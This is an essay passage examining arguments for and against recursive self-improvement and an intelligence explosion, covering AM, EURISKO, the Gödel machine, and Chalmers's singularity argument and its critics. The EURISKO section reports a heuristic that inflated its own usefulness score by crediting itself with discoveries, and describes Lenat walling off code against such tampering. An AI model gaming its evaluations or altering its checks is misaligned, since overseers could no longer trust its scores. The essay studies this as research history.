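Practically any laptop is universal in Turing's sense, apart from its limited memory, yet most programs on a laptop never get better at anything. Hall therefore asks whether learning has its own kind of universality, a level of ability at which a program can improve itself without limit.

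One argument against unlimited learning comes from animals. Crows, dolphins and chimpanzees all learn, but each species seems to have a clear upper limit. A chimpanzee will never build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee, however long it tries. Perhaps people have a limit too, only a higher one. We learn a great deal in childhood, in fairly well-defined phases, and then settle into a stable understanding of the world.

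Hall's argument from inductive bias is more general. Any set of observations fits many rules, so a learner needs a preference among rules, called its inductive bias, before it can predict anything. A strong bias makes learning fast when it suits the subject, but it also rules out more alternatives. The chess program's ten features are a strong bias, which lets it learn from a few games but prevents it from discovering an eleventh. With a weak bias, a program can in theory learn almost anything but takes impossibly long on any problem of realistic size. If every usable learner needs a strong bias, none is universal. Experience up to 2007 supported this conclusion, since even the most promising self-improving programs, AM and EURISKO, had stalled.

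Hall mentions Ray Solomonoff's mathematical method of prediction, which would find any regularity in any sequence of symbols. No computer can carry it out exactly, but computers can approximate it, and Hall sees no barrier to ever better approximations. This counts against a proof that all learners must stop at some fixed level, but it doesn't help anyone build a good learner.

Hall is persuaded by a comparison between individual scientists and the scientific community. An individual has a limited memory, dies, and may keep the wrong bias for life. The community outlives its members and contains people with many different biases, so somebody may eventually try one that suits the problem. Hall's example is Alfred Wegener, who argued for continental drift against geological orthodoxy. Science has also gone far beyond what human brains evolved to handle. For example, mathematicians can represent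 a four-dimensional object and work out its properties, even though nobody can picture one. Hall sees no upper bound on what science can learn, and concludes that a machine able to imitate the whole community would be a universal learner.

This is a good reply to the claim that a fixed brain soon exhausts what it can learn, but it is weaker evidence that there is no limit. A few centuries of growth are compatible with a very high limit, just as six tenfold improvements were in the earlier example. The community also isn't a fixed design. Its members' brains have stayed nearly the same, but it has added people, instruments, mathematical notation, libraries and computers, and has changed how it trains its members and checks their work.

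Hall also concluded that if unlimited improvement takes a community of minds at the level of research scientists, a single AI with average human ability won't set it off, and any takeoff will be slower than many people imagined. This reasoning relied partly on a prediction that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was so undeveloped, but programming has turned out to be one of the things AI does best. The point about needing a community doesn't depend on that prediction. That need may also be less of an obstacle than it sounds, because a developer who has one such program can run many copies of it, although identical copies would share the same bias.

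### The human brain as a fixed design

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects blog posts, mostly from 2008, in which Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued over how quickly an AI might improve itself. They disagreed about what the human case implies for AI.

Yudkowsky describes the brain as a "protected interpreter" that runs in the background while knowledge accumulates. We have the same brain regions as the first farmers, but people have since invented writing, mathematics and experimental science, some of which are methods for making further discoveries. These inventions changed how people use their brains but had only a shallow effect on how brains work. The first person to discover Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, could not rewire their own brain to follow it.

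Yudkowsky's account agrees with the objection to the simple claim. He says that people used existing knowledge to gain more for thousands of years, and growth sped up, with no significant redesign of the brain. But he adds that the brain's fixed design contributed most to this growth. We overlook that design because everyone we meet shares it, and we have to look at chimpanzees to see the effect of a different one. The human brain is only about three times as large as we would expect for a primate of our size, yet explaining the experimental method to a chimpanzee achieves nothing. So the brain's design seems to matter enormously for whether a mind can do science at all, even though it hasn't visibly stopped science from growing.

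An AI could change the layer that people can't. Suppose a programmer asks an AI for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming problem, but if the AI's own memory uses the old algorithm, it can install the new one in itself and work on the next problem with a better memory. Yudkowsky thinks such a process would either stall almost immediately or accelerate dramatically, and that the steady growth of human knowledge is therefore a poor guide to it.

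Hanson tested this against history. If changes to the deeper layers matter most, the largest jumps in growth should coincide with them. He counts three great accelerations of similar size: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Writing appeared around the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote didn't help much with crops. Hanson attributes farming to the slow accumulation of knowledge about plants and animals. He suspects that industry took off because of networks of specialists rather than scientific thinking, which had appeared many times before without much effect.

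Yudkowsky answered that he had never meant to predict growth in population or output. A better method of invention might affect those figures only much later, or not at all if it was used to make weapons. That is fair, but it leaves little historical evidence for his theory. Hanson then asked why we should expect the next change of this kind to speed things up if past ones didn't reliably do so. Yudkowsky's best answer is that the next one would be different in kind, because the system would be changing itself. Human history contains no example of that, so it provides little evidence either way.

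Hanson also questioned whether changes to a mind's own architecture deserve special treatment, since many inventions have extended what people can deliberately change, and each made other improvements easier. Yudkowsky replied that inventing farming and rewriting one's own source code are at least different things and might have different effects. The distinction seems worth keeping, if only because an improvement to farming helps the inventor think only indirectly, through better food or more colleagues, while an improvement to a mind's memory algorithm directly helps it with the next problem.

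Another of Hanson's objections is harder to answer. He argues that the ability to change their own deepest layer "need not give such systems anything like the wisdom" to change it usefully. In a 2010 post, he compared minds to cities. New York works well because countless details fit together in ways nobody fully understands, and no theory of cities would let a planner design a vastly better one from scratch. If minds are similar, an AI with complete access to its own code would still improve slowly, one detail at a time, and would break things along the way. The comparison may exaggerate the difficulty, since a developer can copy a program, alter the copy and discard it if it gets worse, which nobody can do with New York. But the developer would still need changes worth testing and a reliable way to tell which of them are improvements.

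## Programs that rewrite their own rules: EURISKO and the Gödel machine

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began work on EURISKO in 1976. The program tried changes to its own rules and kept those that seemed to work. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that would change itself only after proving that the change was worth making.

### AM's fixed heuristics

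EURISKO grew out of AM (Automated Mathematician), which Lenat wrote for his doctorate at Stanford. AM explored elementary mathematics with no particular problem to solve. It started with 115 concepts from set theory, such as equality and union, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for creating and judging new concepts. AM could add new concepts but not new heuristics.

AM's most important step was from sets to numbers. It found very few examples of equal lists and had a heuristic for generalising any concept with few examples, so it relaxed equality into a test of whether two lists have the same length. It then used another heuristic to find a standard form that would make all lists of the same length identical, which it produced by replacing every element with the symbol T. The list T, T, T can stand for the number three, and joining two such lists adds their numbers. AM went on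 to multiplication, and then to divisors by applying a heuristic for studying the inverse of any interesting operation. It then searched for extreme cases and found the numbers with only two divisors, the primes.

In *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, Lenat reports that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts and theorems in an hour. AM proposed the theorems because they fitted the examples it had tried, but it didn't prove them. For instance, it restricted addition to primes and found that the sums covered the even numbers. This is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

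AM's progress slowed sharply after about 200 discoveries, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984). It began defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even, and the share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10 per cent. Lenat suspected that the heuristics, which he had written for sets, were poorly suited to numbers. But when he added new heuristics by hand, the share rose only slightly.

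Haase (1987, *Discovery Systems*) found a more specific fault while rebuilding the program. The heuristic that produced numbers recognised only a few simple ways that lists can be alike, such as having the same elements in a different order. A list of Ts had no further structure for it to work on, so AM used this heuristic once and never again. Haase argues that a discovery program must be able to use its own results as raw material, because otherwise it is limited to combinations of the concepts it started with. With 115 concepts, for example, an operation that combines two of them has only 13,225 ordered pairs to try. AM could reuse many of its other discoveries, so this fault was only part of the problem.

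### Heuristics that change heuristics

Lenat's remedy was to let the program work on its heuristics the same way it worked on its mathematical concepts. EURISKO stores both concepts and heuristics as records with labelled slots, so a heuristic can examine, alter or create another heuristic. In *A Program That Learns New Heuristics and Domain Concepts*, Lenat saw no need for a separate class of rules about rules.

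He describes how EURISKO generalised a heuristic labelled H12. Each heuristic had a quick test for whether it might apply to a task and a slower test for whether it really did. EURISKO had used H12 successfully many times, which triggered another heuristic that recommended generalising any successful operator. The quick test in H12 required several conditions joined by "and", so EURISKO made a copy that joined them with "or". The copy passed the quick test much more often but passed the slower test no more often than H12, so the extra checking was wasted.

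EURISKO deleted the copy and wrote a few new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One forbade replacing "and" with "or" in the conditions of a heuristic, another forbade generalising the quick test at all, and a third forbade changing the main connective in any slot. Most of these were probably too sweeping, so EURISKO obeyed each only with some probability and recorded the results. It kept the first permanently, along with a variant of the second. EURISKO had thus changed its method of changing heuristics, which AM could never do.

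Heuristics could also alter the standards by which EURISKO judged them. Every heuristic had a usefulness score of up to about 1,000, and one new heuristic quickly reached 999. Lenat found that it did no useful work, but added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a highly rated conjecture. Heuristics could have tampered in the same way with any safeguard written in the ordinary code, so Lenat put a small part of the program where the rest could not modify it.

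Another new heuristic recommended deleting every heuristic that the program itself had created. Luckily, it was one of the first that EURISKO deleted.

Lenat also wrote EURISKO's control loop, which chose a task, carried it out and reviewed the result, as a set of editable concepts so that the program could improve it. He reports that its attempts "always resulted in bugs".

### The Traveller tournaments

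EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Designing one ship involved about 50 choices with around ten options each, which gave roughly 10⁵⁰ possible designs, and a fleet could have up to 100 ships. Lenat entered the rules as 146 concepts and supplied a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO changed the fleet, simulated battles between versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design heuristics. Its changes were random at first, but the heuristics increasingly guided them.

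The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most human players brought about twenty ships with one enormous gun each. In a typical battle, EURISKO's fleet had 46 ships left when its opponent was down to one. The fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although Lenat had never played the game before.

Many of EURISKO's discoveries were loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew and put 101 people on them, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

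For 1982, the organisers changed the rules and, according to Johnson, announced the final version only about a week in advance. Lenat said a week would not have been enough in the first year. But many of the general heuristics from 1981 still applied, including one that favoured nearly extreme designs over moderate or completely extreme ones. EURISKO used them to produce a very different fleet of fast, unarmoured ships, which also won. The organisers then told Lenat they would end the tournaments if he entered and won again, so he withdrew.

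The second win is the best evidence that EURISKO had become better at designing fleets, rather than just finding one good fleet. It isn't conclusive, because Lenat had also gained a year's experience, and he reports no comparison run under the new rules without the old heuristics. A more direct comparison comes from a simulation of biological evolution, in which Lenat says the animals hardly improved under random mutation but improved quickly when heuristics guided the mutations. He gives no figures.

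Lenat contributed heavily to EURISKO's Traveller wins. The program spent about 1,300 hours of computing time on the game, and after every twelve hours or so he deleted heuristics that he thought were wrong and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for winning and EURISKO 40 per cent, and thought that neither could have won alone. Because Lenat kept revising the program's rules, the wins don't show how far it would have got by itself.

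### Why the representation mattered

Lenat and the computer scientist John Seely Brown later attributed AM's early success to its programming language, Lisp, which happened to suit mathematics. AM defined each concept with a short Lisp program and made new concepts by altering these programs. Many useful mathematical ideas are only a few such changes apart in Lisp. For example, AM's definition of a set of sets tested whether something was a set whose members were all sets. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gives the definition of a list of lists, which is also a meaningful concept.

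AM changed definitions without first working out the effects of the changes. This stopped working as it built new concepts from old ones, because the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. Such changes are much more likely to succeed with short expressions, because there are far fewer short expressions to try.

In the first attempts after AM, each heuristic had one slot for its conditions and one for its actions, and some of these slots held more than a page of Lisp. The kinds of edit that had produced good mathematics in AM almost always produced useless or harmful heuristics. Lenat took years to find a solution, which was to split the two slots into dozens of specialised ones. For instance, many heuristics ended by printing a message, so he gave printing its own slot. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the edits began to produce valuable heuristics.

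New subjects required new slots. When EURISKO designed computer chips, the slot for a device's parts came to hold dozens and sometimes hundreds of entries, so the program divided it into separate slots for gates, wires and other components. On average, it defined one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found.

Lenat admits that the explanation is circular, since he derived it from the same successes and failures it is meant to explain. EURISKO's attempts to edit Lisp programs, including its own code, provide some evidence for it. EURISKO succeeded only with functions that Lenat had already divided into slots, while random changes to ordinary blocks of code usually caused errors. But the functions divided into slots may also have been simpler, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of representation.

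Haase adds that some of the apparent meaning came from the observer. AM produced lists of Ts, and Lenat named them "Numbers". Someone who already knows arithmetic will see more in those lists than the program could use.

Tom Dietterich, another computer scientist, called AM a methodological failure because nobody did follow-up studies to find out why it had worked and then stopped. Outsiders could hardly study EURISKO because Lenat kept its code private. White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, describes how hobbyists found both programs in a Stanford archive in 2023, after Lenat's death. One hobbyist has since run EURISKO with almost no changes, so researchers could now test Lenat's explanation by giving the same heuristics different slots.

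If Lenat was right, letting the program change its heuristics moved the limit on progress but didn't remove it. AM depended on a fixed set of heuristics. EURISKO could write new ones, but only after Lenat had found a suitable representation, which EURISKO then had to keep extending. It still depended on a small set of general operations for combining and altering concepts, on control code it couldn't edit successfully, and on Lenat's regular pruning.

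EURISKO had difficulty finding the good programs among those it could in principle write. Hall describes the same problem as a "search-limited ceiling on complexity". EURISKO didn't necessarily have a ceiling in the strict sense, since the set of programs it could write had no obvious best member.

### What a Gödel machine must prove

EURISKO could evaluate a new heuristic only by using it for a while, and a bad one could do damage in the meantime. A Gödel machine rewrites its software only after proving that the particular rewrite is better than continuing without it.

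The machine receives inputs, some of which are rewards, and produces outputs. Its initial program has two parts that share computing time. The problem solver deals with the outside world and may perform quite poorly at first. The proof searcher looks for useful rewrites and for proofs of their value.

Every proof starts from axioms, which are statements that the designer supplies and the machine treats as true. They describe:

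- how the hardware's state changes from one step to the next;
- how actions and computing steps affect rewards and costs;
- what the designer knows about the environment;
- the ordinary rules of arithmetic, probability and handling symbols;
- the machine's initial state, including its complete program;
- the utility function, which defines what the machine is trying to maximise.

A typical utility function is the total reward that the machine can expect for the rest of its life:

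u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here s is the machine's current state, including its program, and Env is the environment. The reward at time t is r(t), T is the end of the machine's lifetime, and E means the average over possible futures, weighted by their probability. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine has to find a short round trip through a network before a deadline. Its only reward comes at the end and equals 1 divided by the length of the best route found.

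The proof searcher tries out small programs that write proofs line by line. They can copy in an axiom, apply a rule of logic to earlier lines, or record a fact about the current contents of memory. They can't write an invalid line, because the only operations available to them are valid ones. They can also write a candidate rewrite, which Schmidhuber calls a switchprog. The search succeeds when it proves this target theorem:

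u(run the switchprog now) > u(keep the present program and go on searching)

The machine then runs the switchprog at once.

The right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite that the machine would find later. Suppose a machine has a million steps left, earns one point for each puzzle it solves, and takes 100 steps per puzzle. A rewrite that takes 1,000 steps to install would reduce this to 50 steps per puzzle. Continued searching would, after 100,000 steps, find a method that needs only 20. This example ignores the time spent on searching and on installing the later method.

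| Choice | Total puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Keep the present program and go on searching | 46,000 |
| Install the rewrite and go on searching | 46,980 |
| Install a version of the rewrite that deletes the proof searcher | 19,980 |

The theorem holds for the rewrite that keeps the proof searcher but not for the rewrite that deletes it, even though the second immediately doubles the machine's speed.

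Schmidhuber calls a proved rewrite globally optimal, by which he means that, if the axioms are true, making the rewrite now has a higher expected value than waiting for any alternative that the present search would find. The new program may not be the best possible one, or even a good one, because a very poor program could make a provably worthwhile change and still be very poor.

### What it can rewrite and what holds it back

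A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its software, including the problem solver, the proof searcher and the procedure that checks for the target theorem. It does not need to prove separately that a new proof searcher would be better at finding further improvements, because the utility function already counts the rewards from those improvements. It could also replace its axioms or utility function, but only if it proved that the change was worthwhile according to the present ones, a test that most changes of goal would fail.

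The machine can't change its hardware just by rewriting its program. It might be able to order faster chips through its outputs, but it would need axioms about suppliers and installation to prove the order was worthwhile. Until then, its memory and speed limit both the problem solver and the search for proofs.

The initial axioms are a more serious constraint. Like the ten features in the chess program, they limit which improvements are possible, since the machine can't make an improvement unless the axioms and its observations can establish its value. If an axiom is false, a valid proof may lead to a harmful rewrite. For instance, if the axioms understate the time needed to read from memory, the machine might install a slower program. A designer can describe a computer's circuits fairly exactly, but not the economy, other people or most of the physical world. Axioms about probabilities help,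 but someone still has to choose the probabilities.

Even with true axioms, the machine will miss some improvements. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic, and that a computer can list, leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable, and some of these may be about useful rewrites. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can decide, for every possible self-modification, whether it is an improvement.

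A proof that exists may also take too long to find. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs and gives longer ones a much smaller share. Suppose each extra binary digit halves a program's share and the computer performs a billion steps a second. A program 50 digits long would advance one step about every 13 days, and one 80 digits long would advance one step about every 38 million years. The machine could in principle replace this method with a much better one, but it would first have to use the slow method to prove that the replacement was worthwhile. Starting with a better searcher would reduce this problem but wouldn't make the axioms more accurate.

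The last difficulty arises when a rewrite produces a program that will also rewrite itself on the basis of proofs. The old program can't justify the new one's future changes by using the same axioms to prove that whatever the new one proves is true. A consistent set of axioms that includes arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that all its theorems are true either. Arguing one statement at a time doesn't work either. By Löb's theorem, a related result from 1955, such a system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements that it can already prove.

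The machine could approve a new program that reasons from weaker axioms, since a stronger system can sometimes prove that a weaker one is reliable. But if every version had to use weaker axioms than the last, the machine would gradually lose the ability to justify further changes. Some rewrites avoid this problem. For example, the machine might prove directly that a new sorting routine gives the same results as the old one in fewer steps, without any general claim about the truth of its proofs.

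Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine. Zhang and colleagues report that practical self-improving systems use statistical estimates or tests instead of the proof a Gödel machine requires. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, coding agents rewrite themselves and are tested on benchmarks to see whether the changes helped.

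## Whether the method that produced a machine can be extended

A machine that can't rewrite itself can still have better successors if its builders can improve the process that produced it. The successors don't need to be able to rewrite themselves either.

*The Singularity*, by the philosopher Chalmers (2010), restates I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. The argument's middle step is the claim that the method used to produce a machine can be extended.

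### Three premises

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
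3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also assumes there are no "defeaters", things that stop intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. For example, a war might destroy the laboratories, energy might run out, or governments might ban the research. This condition doesn't make the argument trivial, because the second premise would still be false if nobody could design anything more intelligent than a person, even in ideal circumstances.

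For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine and that we will eventually be able to emulate it, meaning simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to produce it faster. *The Singularity: A Reply* (Chalmers, 2012), his response to 26 commentaries, gives the argument from evolution a secondary role, because intelligence might evolve only by extraordinary luck and we would still find ourselves on one of the few planets where it had.

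### Which methods are extendible

A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Chalmers argues that if we build AI at all, we will use an extendible method, and that we will soon extend it and get AI+.

Human reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't obvious that the method can be extended to create greater intelligence. As Chalmers points out, better sex doesn't lead to more intelligent babies. Genetic engineering might change this. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because once a simulation matches the brain, making it more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent.

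Other methods look more promising. Programmers can improve almost every program ever written, so they could presumably improve an AI they had written directly. If they had produced it by machine learning, they could improve the learning algorithm or train it for longer. If they had used artificial evolution, such as a genetic algorithm, they could improve the procedure or run it for longer.

A method that can't be extended might still lead to one that can. Researchers could run emulated brains on faster hardware, set large groups of them to work on AI, or experiment on them to learn how thinking works. They could also try to improve human brains directly, with drugs, surgery or implants. Chalmers expects that to be at most a first stage, because the biological core would still limit speed and perhaps the kinds of thinking possible until it was replaced.

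Chalmers says that once we have an extendible method, AI+ follows from the definition. But the method has to be extendible far enough to produce AI+, which must surpass the most intelligent person. AI might be only as intelligent as an average person, so an easy improvement might still fall short of AI+.

Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, objected that designing something more intelligent than ourselves would require complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers replied that learning and evolution can produce abilities without a designer who understands them, and by a route different from the human one. This seems right, since someone who writes a chess program that tunes its own weights doesn't need to know the best weights or even be good at chess.

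Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, asked why we should expect to improve the learning algorithm soon after it gives us AI. Progress on such algorithms had been neither especially fast nor easy, and their performance on a task often reaches a level that no amount of tuning will raise. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech but no better at improving deep learning. Walsh thinks people who argue for an intelligence explosion confuse intelligence at a task with the ability to improve that intelligence.

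This objection to the step from AI to AI+ is weaker than it appears, because people can still do the improving at that stage. Walsh also says that the recent gains from deep learning came largely from more data and deeper networks, which is the kind of extension Chalmers had in mind. The objection matters more for the next step, when machines have to improve machines. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) conceded that this was probably the strongest of Walsh's six objections, but replied that a system better than people at everything would also be better at AI research. Such a system could still fall short of what another large improvement requires.

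### The proportionality thesis

To get from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers imagines a series of systems. AI₀, which may be human, creates the first AI+, called AI₁, and δ is the difference in intelligence between the two. Each system AIₙ after that creates AIₙ₊₁, which is more intelligent than AIₙ by at least δ. If every system in the series can create the next, enough steps will lead to AI++.

Whether steps of size δ ever add up to AI++ depends on how we measure them. Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as some fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100. If each system is 10 per cent more intelligent than its creator, the series passes 100 times the starting level in the 49th generation.

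To explain why each system can create a better one, Chalmers relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that any increase in intelligence brings a proportional increase in skill at designing intelligent systems. If AI₁ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its creator, the best system it can design should be at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the best its creator could design.

The thesis has to hold for only one type of system, and only for the 49 or so generations we need, as long as we can build a first AI+ of that type. A program much less intelligent than a human could also start the series if it could design something significantly better than itself. Chalmers gives the Gödel machine as a theoretical example.

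### When each gain is half the last

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious way the thesis could fail. A 10 per cent increase in intelligence might lead to only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The table compares the total gain with the gain from a steady 10 per cent increase per generation.

| Generation | Total gain if each gain is 10% | Total gain if each gain is half the last |
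|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 21% | 15.5% |
| 3 | 33% | 18.4% |
| 5 | 61% | 20.6% |
| 10 | 159% | 21.3% |
| No limit on generations | No limit | About 21.4% |

Every system in the right-hand column is more intelligent than its creator and can design a better successor, so the method of making them never stops working. But the series ends up only about 21 per cent above where it began. If AI₀ were as intelligent as an average person, its descendants might never match the most intelligent people.

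Yampolskiy answers that diminishing returns needn't impose a ceiling, because series such as 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grow without limit. That is true, but it doesn't help much here because the growth can be extremely slow. Suppose the first generation raised intelligence by 10 per cent, the second by 10/2 per cent, the third by 10/3 per cent, and so on. Intelligence would reach 100 times its starting level only after about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations. At one generation per second, this would take more than a hundred times the age of the universe.

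Chalmers thinks returns are more likely to increase. A 10 per cent gain in relevant abilities could lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, and so to a next gain of well over 10 per cent. For example, he suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, but that it enabled Turing to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

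Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes two objections to this example. The first is that it comes from a single, unusually favourable moment early in the history of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. Returns can be high at the start of a field, but the argument works only if they stay high for dozens of generations, and one early success is little evidence of that.

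Thorstad's other objection is that the example switches between intelligence and design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, so design ability must depend on more than intelligence. Restating the example in terms of design ability alone doesn't fix it, because Turing's computers couldn't design anything, and the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was arguably enormous. I think these objections succeed against the example, but they don't show that the proportionality thesis is false.

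### An argument without a single scale of intelligence

Some people doubt that intelligence is one thing, or that a measure designed for people would be meaningful for machines. Chalmers therefore restates the argument using two abilities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that a system with more G is also better, by at least the same proportion, at creating systems with G. H is an ability we care about, and it increases if G increases enough. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning.

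To make this exact, let G(x) be the amount of G that system x has, and let G′(x) be the largest amount of G in any system that x is able to create. G is self-amplifying, starting from us, if two conditions hold:

- G′(us) > G(us), so we can create a system with more G than we have.
- If a and b are in the series that starts with us, and G(a) > G(b), then G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

Suppose human programmers score 100 for G and can create a program that scores 110. The program has 1.1 times the programmers' ability, so it can create one that scores at least 1.1 × 110, or 121. That program can create one that scores at least 133.1, and so on without limit.

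The link between G and H can be much looser. Chalmers requires only that for any level of H, some level of G is high enough to guarantee it. If a 100-fold increase in reasoning required a 1,000-fold increase in programming ability, the series in this example would reach both in 73 generations.

A system with high G doesn't need to have H itself, as long as it can create other systems that do. Someone who plays chess badly can write a program that plays well. Chalmers doubts that skill at design goes along with happiness, but finds it somewhat more plausible that this skill goes along with the ability to create happy systems, if the designers choose to use that ability.

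This version avoids the objection that there is no single property called intelligence. It also partly answers the worry that intelligence and design skill don't go together, because we can choose design skill as G from the start. We then need a separate reason to expect the result to matter to us. An explosion in programming ability might not bring much progress in science or peacemaking, and Chalmers leaves open how strongly such abilities are correlated.

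The argument still relies on the proportionality thesis, which is now part of the definition of a self-amplifying ability. The second condition also depends on the scale. If we replace the scores 100, 110 and 121 with their base-10 logarithms, they become 2, 2.041 and 2.083. The programs and what each can create are unchanged, but the proportional gains now shrink, so the condition fails. Chalmers recognises this problem and says the argument needs a measure that fits our intuitive idea of intelligence, but it's unclear how we would tell which numerical scale for design ability does that.

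### Limits and local peaks

Chalmers doubts that people are already close to the highest possible intelligence, because it would be surprising if evolution had recently arrived at the limit. His argument seems strong, since computers don't have to fit through a birth canal or run on very little power, as brains do.

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that a Turing machine can never create a system that computes more than a Turing machine can, so ordinary AI can never lead to AI++. Chalmers answers that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein could all belong to the class of systems that a Turing machine can match. If so, that class spans a huge range of intelligence, and the theory of computation gives no reason to think humans are near the top of it.

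Another possibility is that we are on a local peak. If we picture possible minds as a landscape in which height is intelligence, someone who only takes small steps uphill will get stuck on the first hilltop, even if there is a mountain across the valley. Chalmers replies that this landscape has an enormous number of dimensions, so many paths might lead upwards. Designers can also do what he calls "hill-leaping", which means noticing a better region some distance away and going straight there.

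Both replies make a permanent dead end less likely, but they don't make progress easy. A landscape with more directions takes longer to search, and someone has to recognise a distant region as better before leaping to it. EURISKO could in principle write a vast number of programs, but it had trouble finding good ones.

Chalmers adds that even if we were close to the best possible algorithms, speed and numbers could make up much of the difference. He imagines a being that could do in one second what took hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project five years. It would be far more capable than we are, whether or not we called it more intelligent.

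### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. He thinks a claim this extraordinary needs very strong evidence to be credible, and points out that fast growth often doesn't last. For example, a well-known 1960 model of world population implied that the population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept growing in the same way.

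Thorstad's most important argument is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. Every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and chips kept improving at the usual rate only because companies spent far more on research. He argues that AIs doing research would face the same problem, because the difficulty comes from the subject and not from who studies it.

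Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If we can make nine-tenths of a computation as fast as we like but can't speed up the rest, the whole computation can become at most ten times faster. New hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, which better software can't make thousands of times faster overnight. Chips also overheat if too much energy passes through them, and the smallest transistors are already approaching the size of atoms.

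Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources we put into it. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but it would be odd to say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, performance improved only linearly as computing power grew exponentially.

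The chess and Go figures use Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. The odds may not be the right measure of intelligence, but we can't infer slow growth in intelligence from a straight line on one scale.

The argument that ideas get harder to find is more serious, but it doesn't settle the matter either. It shows that the same research effort produces less progress over time. But in an intelligence explosion, the effort would grow, because each generation would supply more and better researchers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 economic model, finds that automated research can offset this difficulty, because progress in one field helps research in others and higher output pays for more research. Whether these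 effects are strong enough depends on the model's parameter values.

*Rebooting the Singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025) answers Thorstad partly by separating a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. I find this persuasive within limits. Chalmers's own conclusion allows decades for each of the later steps and doesn't require growth to keep accelerating. But it does require large gains to continue for many generations, so bottlenecks and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas still count against it.

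In a discussion of the paper, a critic doubted that running more copies of an AI researcher is like hiring more people, since identical copies share the same blind spots. A co-author replied that copies of an excellent researcher could retrain and develop different ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring eventually runs out of excellent people. Both points seem right, and which matters more probably depends on how many copies there are and how different they can become.

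### Heylighen's objection from embodiment

Francis Heylighen, who works on cybernetics, doubted that AI would have what makes people intelligent, because he thought intelligence depends on having a body in a rich environment as well as on processing information. Chalmers replied that AI could have a body and such an environment too. Engineers could put the AI in a robot among other intelligent systems, or simulate a brain together with its surroundings. Simulating the surroundings would need more computing power, but the argument would otherwise stay the same.

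Heylighen also suggested that a lack of values could act like a shortage of resources, making an apparent explosion slow down and level off. According to Chalmers, Heylighen's only reason was that values require a rich environment, in which case an AI with such an environment wouldn't have this problem.

These replies are convincing about whether such an AI is possible, but less so about whether the method of making it would be easy to extend. If an AI had to learn by acting in the physical world, a better learning algorithm might not be enough to improve the next generation. It might also need a better body, more varied experience, and time to see the results of its actions, since a faster processor doesn't speed up physical processes such as plant growth or rusting.

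### Why extendibility is not enough

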